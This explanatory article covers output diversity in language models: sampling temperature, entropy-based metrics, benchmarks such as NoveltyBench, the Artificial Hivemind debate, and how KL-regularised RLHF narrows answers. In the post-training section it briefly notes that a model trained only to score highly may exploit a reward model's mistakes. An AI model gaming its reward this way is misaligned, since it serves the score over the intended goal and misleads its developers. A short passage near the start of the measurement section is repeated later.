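# Output diversity in language models: weighing variety against helpfulness and safety

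## What is output diversity, and when is it wanted?

Output diversity is the degree to which a language model's answers to the same prompt differ in content. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their word choice is partly random, so the same request sent twenty times could get twenty different replies, but the replies are often nearly identical. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Valparaíso is a good answer, so the problem is visible only when the request is repeated.

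Diversity is a property of a set of answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on restoring variety to chat models, states that a single item cannot be diverse. It also distinguishes lexical diversity, which is variety of wording, from variety of meaning. Ten paraphrases of one joke have high lexical diversity but almost no output diversity.

### How a model draws an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product over its tokens:

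p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1})

An even spread over valid answers, meaning answers that meet the request, needs an uneven spread over tokens. The model has to weight each token by the number of valid answers it can lead to. For example, suppose the prompt is "Name a US state" and every word is one token. Four states begin with "New", so a model that gave all fifty states the same chance would put 4/50 = 0.08 on "New" as the first token, and then 1/4 on each of York, Jersey, Mexico and Hampshire. New York would have probability 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, or one in fifty.

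Temperature, written T, is a setting that reshapes the token probabilities before each draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the results again add up to one:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_w p(w)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the token probabilities are unchanged. Below 1, likely tokens become more probable and the others less so, and as T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. Above 1, the probabilities become more even. Users of commercial models cannot always rely on this setting. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put one-word questions to 105 models through a routing service, then repeated them with a requested temperature of 0. The answers stayed as varied as before for 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

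A small example makes the spread measurable. Suppose someone asks for a joke about coffee, and a model has five jokes to offer, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. (Each figure is the total for one joke, over all the ways of wording it.) The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ p ln p ≈ 1.45,

and its exponential, exp(H), is about 4.3. This is the effective number of jokes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain the quantity through a fair die: exp(H) is the number of sides on a die that would be exactly as unpredictable as the model. Five equally likely jokes would give 5. If the favourite took 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, the effective number would fall to about 1.25, although a plain count of the jokes would still come to five. Ecologists use entropy in a similar way to quantify biodiversity.

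If the first token settles which joke follows, temperature acts on the five jokes directly:

| Temperature | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Joke 5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 4.8 |

The table makes raising the temperature look better than it is, because all five options are jokes. In a real model, flattening the distribution also raises the probability of tokens that lead to nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure validity and diversity separately. Validity is the total probability of valid answers. Diversity is exp(H), computed over the valid answers alone and divided by their number. If the five coffee jokes were the only valid ones, the model at temperature 1 would have a validity of 1 and a diversity of 4.3/5,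 or about 0.86. This definition assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable, which is reasonable for US states but doubtful for jokes.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the output of a base model with that of a model given further training, called post-training. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, plant-variety treaties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training usually has three stages.

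Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect pairs of prompts and good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses token by token, as it earlier learned to predict web pages. This teaches it to answer in the format of an assistant.

Preference optimization then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a human or another model has judged one response better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs.

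Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a rule that checks answers. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, the model earns a reward on a maths problem only if its answer is correct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts its openly documented models through the three stages in this order, and also releases a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

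An aligned model is more helpful and safer than its base model, but its outputs are usually less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this loss of diversity in summarization, reasoning and open-ended writing. Yang and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama models, measured exp(H) per token, which is the effective number of next steps, and found that alignment cuts it by a factor of two to five. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which nearly all the probability is concentrated on one or a few of many valid answers.

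The reward model used in RLHF makes mistakes, and a language model trained only to score highly may end up exploiting them, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, often the one from supervised fine-tuning, as a reference. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. This is called the KL penalty because it measures that movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty discourages the movement (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

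Suppose the reference model tells the five coffee jokes with the probabilities above. A new model that always told the first joke would have a divergence of ln(1/0.40), or 0.92. If it always told the fifth, the divergence would be ln(1/0.08), or 2.53. The penalty is larger for moving towards an answer that the reference model made unlikely. A model that stops varying incurs the smallest penalty by settling on the reference model's most likely answer. So the penalty holds a model near its starting point, which is not quite the same as protecting variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work would drop the penalty for long reasoning tasks, where it seems needlessly conservative.

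### Between draws, between models, inside an answer

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two of them: repetition within one model, whose answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and similarity between models, where separate systems arrive at the same ideas. Either can occur without the other. In Parikh's test, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, repeated itself but differed from most other models, naming gouda as its cheese in all eight runs where most models favour cheddar. Conversely, if a hundred models all had the five-joke distribution, each would be fairly varied, but a person who consulted three of them would get no more variety than from asking one of them three times. Parikh thinks real assistants come close to this on one-word questions.

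A single answer can also contain several options. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes this "intra-response pluralism" from diversity across responses. Suppose a model replies to every request with a list of all five coffee jokes. Its effective number of answers is 1 because every reply has the same content, so a metric that compares repeated samples would rate the model as collapsed, even though each reader gets five jokes to choose from.

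### Four prompts

"What is the capital of France?" has one valid answer, so any sampled answer other than Paris is an error, though the wording can vary without harm. Some factual questions have more than one valid answer. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?", to which Joe Biden is a valid answer for the first weeks of January and Donald Trump for the rest of the year.

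"Name a US state" has fifty equally valid answers. *SimpleStrat* (2024) found that GPT-4, then a leading model, gave California 87% of the probability. Even if the remaining 13% were spread evenly over the other 49 states, the effective number of answers would be about 2.4. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. California is a fine answer for someone who needs one example of a state, but a company that generated ten thousand fictional customers this way would get mostly Californians. The exact prompt matters too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models to "randomly" name a state, which makes an even spread part of the request. Without that word, the prompt determines which answers are valid but not how often each should appear.

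A request for a joke has too many valid answers to list. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, give the example of a model that always responds with a knock-knock joke. They argue that what counts as a meaningful difference depends on the task. In creative writing it is a difference in plot, genre or setting, while in a maths problem the strategy may vary but the answer must not. Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different" under a general instruction, and eleven others did so using a definition made for each type of task. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90. The study was small and left out the maths problems, but it suggests that people's ordinary sense of a meaningful difference is close to the task-specific definitions. A model should not tell all jokes equally often, though, because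 people want good ones more often than weak ones.

People who ask "Is it wrong to eat meat?" disagree about the answer. Jain and colleagues count two replies to a request for an opinion as different if they take different views. By that standard, a model that said yes to one person and no to the next would do well, but it would be giving out moral verdicts at random. A model could instead give everyone the same verdict or the same survey of the main positions. According to Dhingra, current models tend to give the survey, which makes their replies vary less.

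Open prompts are common. Jiang and colleagues filtered logs of real conversations with GPT-4 down to 37,426 short English queries and had GPT-4o sort them. It classed 26,070, about 70%, as open to several valid answers and 8,817 as closed. The share is rough because a model assigned the labels and the filter was narrow. A single request can also be open in one part and closed in another. According to Dhingra's analysis, a model asked how to manage severe chronic pain should be consistent about drug interactions and safe doses but vary the treatments it suggests.

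### One draw at a time

Most users ask once and read one answer, from which they can learn almost nothing about what else the model could have written. If the reply is the first coffee joke, it may have come from the model that produces it 40% of the time or from the one that produces it 96% of the time. People who build products on language models run into this problem constantly. In the interviews behind *Beyond One Output* (2026), one participant said she had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find rare behaviours. Another called it "a huge problem" that an output from one model could equally have come from a different one.

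The benefits of variety show up over many responses or many people. If two strangers each ask the 40% model for a coffee joke, they get the same one about 27% of the time, compared with about 92% for the 96% model. Someone who asks the 96% model ten times has a two-in-three chance of hearing only its most common joke, which almost never happens with the 40% model.

Suppose raters give the first joke 7 points out of 10 and each of the others 6.5. The varied model averages 6.7, and a model that tells the first joke every time averages 7. When raters judge one answer at a time, variety lowers the average by 0.3 points, and the score doesn't measure its benefits.

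## How is diversity measured, and how alike are the answers of today's models?

Time was an unusually favourable example, though. Of the twelve topics, which also included love, food and the Internet, it had the highest mean similarity between answers from the same model. When Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the answers of all 15 models, time was the third least varied topic.

Models already produce the rare metaphors under the plain prompt, so a different prompt might lead them to produce those metaphors more often. If models could produce only the river and the weaver, developers would have to retrain them to get anything else. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompt did raise measured variety.

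In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers and found that over 90% of them score a single answer per prompt. To measure diversity, researchers instead usually draw ten or fifty answers to the same prompt. They must then decide which answers count as the same, and much of the disagreement about how alike models are comes from that decision.

Suppose a model answers "Write a metaphor about time" ten times. Eight answers compare time to a river in slightly different words, one compares it to a thief, and one compares it to a weaver. The set contains three ideas, but someone who asked only once would probably get the river.

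### Scoring ten metaphors

The simplest metrics count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score of a set is the number of different n-grams in it divided by the total. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Our hours flow like water" have no run in common, so they score 1. The second pair scores higher even though it expresses one idea in two ways, while the first pair expresses two separate ideas. The metric takes little compute and measures lexical diversity reasonably well, but it measures output diversity poorly.

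Researchers use embeddings to get past the wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual metric is the average over all pairs of answers:

mean similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

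Ten metaphors make 45 pairs, 28 of which pair one river with another. Suppose each pair of rivers has a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair 0.7. The average is 0.82. But ten mild rewordings of a single metaphor could also average 0.82, so you can't tell from the average whether the thief and the weaver are there. Some papers instead report the average dissimilarity, called Rao's quadratic entropy, which has the same weakness.

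Another approach uses a natural language inference classifier, a model that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A set's contradiction score is the share of its pairs that the classifier labels contradictory. This suits opinions, because "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is fine" contradict each other although they share most of their words. The ten metaphors would probably score close to zero, since calling time a river doesn't contradict calling it a thief.

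If someone sorts the answers by idea first, the count is three, and the effective number follows from the shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

exp(−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1)) = exp(0.64) ≈ 1.9

The Vendi score is an effective number that needs no sorting. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n answers, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues of K/n, which describe how the set spreads over independent directions, add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares:

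Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The Vendi score can't be more accurate than the similarity function it uses. If the similarity were 1 for two metaphors with the same idea and 0 for any others, the eigenvalues would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score would again be 1.9. With the embedding similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 2.1, but ten metaphors with ten different ideas would score only 3.2 because their embeddings are all close together.

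Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort answers into groups. They treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. The program compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group and adds it to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The metric distinct_k is the number of groups among k answers. The classifier's errors will sometimes split one idea into two groups or merge two ideas into one, so the count for any single prompt is rough.

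Variety alone is easy to produce, because random strings of words would all be different. The benchmark's other metric therefore includes quality:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ_{i=1}^{k} p^{i−1} × new_i × u_i

Here u_i is the quality of the i-th answer on a scale from 1 to 10, based on a reward model's score. The factor new_i is 1 if the answer belongs to a group the user has not yet seen and 0 if it is a repeat. The patience p is the chance that a user asks for another answer after reading one. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8, so a user reads about four and a half of ten answers on average. The fraction at the front makes the weights add up to one.

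If all ten metaphors have a quality of 8 and the river, the thief and the weaver come first, utility_10 is 4.4. If the thief and the weaver come last, the score is 2.3, because most users would stop before reaching them.

| Metric | Eight rivers, a thief and a weaver | Ten different ideas |
|---|---|---|
| distinct_10 | 3 | 10 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1.9 | 10 |
| Mean embedding similarity | 0.82 | 0.70 |
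| Vendi score with those similarities | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| utility_10, every answer worth 8 | 2.3 to 4.4 | 8 |

### How many different answers come in ten?

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. Its creators wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took the other 1,000 from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 from 20 models. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers in ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76, the lowest figure of all. Some of the smallest models did far better:

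| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are often less diverse. Diversity declines steadily with size in Google's Gemma 2 family, but in Meta's Llama family the 405B model (B means billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) is more diverse than the 70B one, though they belong to different releases. GPT-4o is also slightly more diverse than GPT-4o mini.

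Llama 3.2 1B gives the most varied answers in the benchmark, but its utility is below GPT-4o's, which suggests that many of its extra answers are poor. Gemma 2 2B has the highest utility, but that ranking depends on the choice of patience. At a patience of 0, utility is just the quality of the first answer, and the larger models score highest. The smaller models gain on them as patience rises. A patience of 0.8 is reasonable for someone brainstorming product names but much too high for people who ask once and leave.

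All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't show which current assistant gives the most varied answers. Parikh's census includes newer models, but tests them only with one-word questions.

### Do different models give the same answers?

NoveltyBench measures repetition within one model. The best-known study of similarity between models is *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues put 100 of the open-ended queries they had found in real conversations to more than 70 models, and they report results for 25 of these in detail. They drew 50 answers per query from each model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens at each step.

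For every pool of 50 answers from one model to one query, they computed the mean embedding similarity, and in 79% of the pools it was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. (The 79% is a share of pools. It does not mean that 79% of all pairs were above 0.8.)

The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, it was 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models in the Qwen series wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This is less surprising because the two come from the same company and presumably share much of their training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that similarities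 between different companies' models may come from shared data or from training on other models' output, but developers publish too little about their training to check this.

They also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query, picked out the 50 most similar to each other, and counted how many models had produced them. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models. If each model's answers resembled only its own other answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

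Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to the metaphor prompt in two dimensions. The 25 models seemed to share just two ideas. In the large group of points on the left, time was a river, and in the smaller group on the right, it was a weaver.

### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them newer than those in the original study, for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, 50 times each. They also reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

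A two-dimensional plot of embeddings discards most of their variation. In the new data, such plots kept only 25 to 41% of it, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Schaeffer and colleagues then ran three clustering methods on embeddings with many more dimensions. The methods found between 4 and 52 groups per topic, never just two, but that range is too wide to settle the number of groups.

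In a more informative test, they used Claude Fable 5 instead of embeddings to identify what each metaphor compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of the 2,150 answers used a river, 4.5% a thief, and 3.3% weaving, supposedly the other cluster. In the new data, 80.5% of 750 answers used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, followed by fire, money, trains, glaciers and many rarer images. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors.

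So the models have one dominant idea and many rare ones. Whether that makes them more diverse than the original plot suggested depends on how one counts. Over every metaphor in the new data, the effective number is 6.23. But that count includes 132 answers that list several metaphors, and most of these lists come from five models. Among the 617 answers that give a single metaphor for time, 85.1% use the river and the effective number is 1.86. That is almost the same as for a set of eight rivers, one thief and one weaver, and slightly less than the 2 for two equal clusters.

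However, time was an unusually favourable example for *Artificial Hivemind*. Of the twelve topics, which also included love, food and the Internet, time had the least varied answers by mean similarity within a model. It had the third least varied when Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the answers of all 15 models.

Metaphors other than the river and the weaver already appear occasionally under the plain prompt, so a different request might bring them out more often without any change to the models. Rewording the prompt did raise measured variety in the same study.

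### How similar are two different ideas?

A similarity of 0.8 looks high mainly because random pairs of answers score so low. A random pair might match a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible replies to the same prompt would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found these pairs by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer for 15 prompts.

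| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |

The similarity of 0.7 between different metaphors in the worked example comes from these measurements. Any two answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and often a length, and the resulting similarity accounts for much of what looked like agreement between ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the similarity of two answers only modestly predicts whether they express the same idea.

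Some excess remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8 in a run that used min-p, a decoding rule meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the 32% from clustering and 3.1 times the 20% from labelling. These ratios are uncertain because the 61.2% seems to be a share of queries rather than pairs. The chart behind it appears to follow the same method as the paper's main chart, which counts queries by their average similarity.

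The full set of pairs includes pairs in which both answers are about rivers, which the comparison set deliberately leaves out, so any group that sometimes repeats itself would show this excess. The excess is evidence that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people would.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is similarly hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, which is the count expected under complete mixing. Complete separation would give a count of 1, so eight is closer to separation than to mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

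The basic measurement did hold up in the reanalysis. Across its 15 models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the mean similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805. The reanalysis used different prompts from the original, so the two results are only loosely comparable, but there is no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to the reanalysis, but they have changed the wording of their paper. The reanalysis quotes the paper as saying that the metaphors "form just two primary clusters". A revised caption calls these "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", and a note now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline". With these changes, Jiang and colleagues concede a good part of the criticism, though they still present the Hivemind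 effect as real.

### Compared with people

"Time is a river" was a common metaphor long before language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that chooses the river is imitating people accurately if eight in ten of them would also choose it, but it has narrowed what they say if only three in ten would. *Artificial Hivemind* collected no human answers to its prompts, so its results can't show which is the case. Even identical answers are weak evidence of narrowing on their own, since many people would complete "as busy as a ..." with the same word.

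Human answers have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers on three prompts, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Zhang and colleagues wrote eight answers of their own to each of the 100 prompts they had picked for NoveltyBench, and these were more varied than the answers of most leading models. They consider this a low estimate of human diversity because they all work or study at the same institution. However, they knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers, and they had picked prompts on which they expected people to differ. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgments, reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' responses to standard creativity tests to be substantially more alike than people's, even after adjusting for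 differences in how the responses were structured.

Both comparisons suggest that models are less varied than people, but creativity tests and hand-picked prompts are a narrow sample of what people ask for. It also matters whether a study compares fifty answers from one model with fifty answers from one person or with one answer each from fifty people. One person would also repeat himself a good deal. Fifty people are the better comparison if the worry is that one model will do the writing that many people used to do.

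### Compared with a web search

For factual topics, researchers can use the web as a baseline. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 models with Google on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as "write me an essay about...", which produced 1.7 million answers. Llama 3.1 70B broke the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and an inference classifier grouped claims that implied each other. The final score is the effective number of claims per topic, which ecologists call Hill–Shannon diversity.

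A difficulty with such scores is that a larger sample turns up more rare claims. Drawing equal numbers from each model does not solve it, because a sample that captures nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer may miss much of what a varied one does. The study therefore estimates each sample's coverage, the share of the model's total probability that belongs to claims already seen:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

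Here n is the sample size, f₁ is the number of claims that appear exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. In the set of ten metaphors, the thief and the weaver appear once each and nothing appears twice, so the coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. This means an eleventh metaphor would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being new. Wright and colleagues shrank the samples with higher coverage until their coverage matched the lowest among the models.

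The baseline was a set of claims extracted in the same way from up to 40 Google results per topic. Every model was less diverse than the search results. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for Google. The search results also had lower coverage than the models' answers, so the real gap is probably larger.

The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly states that GPT-5 gives "at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google". The paper claims that search is at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, since 3,110/2,621 is 1.187. By the same figures, GPT-5 is 15.7% less diverse than Google.

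The study measures a somewhat different kind of diversity from the metaphor experiments, because the prompt varies across the 200 requests on a topic. It also doesn't check whether the claims are true, so a model that invented facts could score higher than one that stated only true ones. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that the number of effective claims was about 24% higher for small models than for medium-sized ones, and about 20% lower for large models. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material. Errors by the small models could also account for part of the difference.

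In three of the four model families, newer releases were more diverse than older ones, with Qwen as the exception. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 showed the largest gains. Wright and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that diversity is stuck or falling. The finding is compatible with the unchanged similarity of 0.805 in the metaphor experiments, since a model can learn more facts about the Berlin Wall and still compare time to a river.

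Models also produced more varied claims when given passages from the top 20 web search results, which raised the effective number of claims by about 70% on average. The gain was larger for the United States than for many other countries, probably because the searches ran in the US region and found more varied material about the country.

Even when the total is high, models' answers can leave out much of what people in a given country know. Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers covered significantly more of the claims in the English articles than of those in the local-language articles, and none of the eight showed the reverse.

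## Why does alignment training narrow a model's answers?

Base models vary their answers more than assistants do, though both learn from the same web text, so repetition in that text can't be the whole explanation for repetitive assistants. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduces variety, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Researchers have since suspected the training objective, the raters' preferences, the example responses that models learn to copy, and the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. There is some evidence for each, and more than one may contribute.

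### The distribution that training aims at

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, developers adjust the model's probabilities π to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r over answers y sampled from the model. The second is the KL penalty of strength β, where π_ref is the reference model and KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The notation omits the prompt because the same objective applies to each prompt separately.

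The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, replace r(y) in the objective with β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, which is the same formula rearranged. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is largest when π = π*. This kind of training therefore teaches the model to imitate π*. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask whether π* itself is diverse. If it isn't, better optimization and more computing power will only bring the model closer to a narrow target.

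Z cancels when one compares two answers a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If a and b earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, so the trained model keeps the reference model's odds between them. Suppose raters like all five coffee jokes equally. If the reference model tells the first joke 40% of the time and the fifth 8% of the time, the trained model will also tell the first joke five times as often as the fifth, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every incorrect answer 0. Training then makes an unusual but correct solution more likely relative to wrong answers, but not relative to the usual solution.

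But small differences in reward have large effects when β is small. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. In the earlier example, where the first coffee joke earns a reward of 7 and the other four earn 6.5, the first joke's odds against the others combined rise from 2:3 to about 99:1. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example with β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value. A gap of only 0.1 then makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely before training.

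A rare answer can also become the most likely one. If the fifth joke had a reward of 7 and the others 6.5, its probability would rise from 8% to about 93% at β = 0.1. It overtakes the first joke once β drops below 0.5/ln(0.40/0.08), or about 0.31. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as a knob for choosing between common answers and better-rewarded rare ones. Two answers with different rewards are equally likely at no more than one value of β.

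*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because exp(r/β) is never zero and so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. The two papers differ in what they mean by collapse. An answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ still counts as preserved under this argument, but no user will ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if all of its high-reward answers have high probability, which is closer to what people want from a chat assistant.

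### When two right answers become one

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either "1" or "2" at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the required format, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually "1", which the base model already preferred.

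The formula for π* explains only part of this. It implies that the trained model should keep the base model's odds between "1" and "2", so training should neither strengthen nor reverse a preference for "1". But in nearly every run, the model stopped producing one of the numbers, and in at least some runs that seems to have been the number the base model preferred.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing the average reward, and argues that the KL penalty opposes this pressure. Without the penalty, a model that always outputs "1" gets the same average reward as one that alternates between "1" and an equally rewarded answer, so the objective does nothing to preserve the mixture. Because the model learns from its own samples, an answer that comes up more often is reinforced more often, and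 a small lead, even an accidental one, can grow. A weak penalty may act too slowly to undo this.

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) analysed four ways of putting such an estimate into the training step. Only one pushes the model in the correct direction on average. In another, the penalty's average effect is zero. The version popularized by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, is also biased. So π* describes the result of perfect training on the stated objective, which may differ from the objective that programs actually optimize.

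### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ π_ref(y) ln(π_ref(y)/π(y))

The forward KL divergence becomes infinite if the new model gives zero probability to anything the reference model might say. Textbooks therefore describe the forward KL as "mass-covering" and the reverse KL as "mode-seeking". Some researchers have hoped that switching to the forward KL would preserve variety.

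GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because the penalty is only one part of the objective. With a forward penalty the optimum is

π_fwd(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their old odds. For unequal rewards, the coffee jokes give a sense of the difference. The table assumes that the first joke earns half a point more than the rest.

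| β | First joke, reverse KL | Effective number | First joke, forward KL | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 3.7 | 52% | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.1 | 89% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.0 | 99% | 1.1 |
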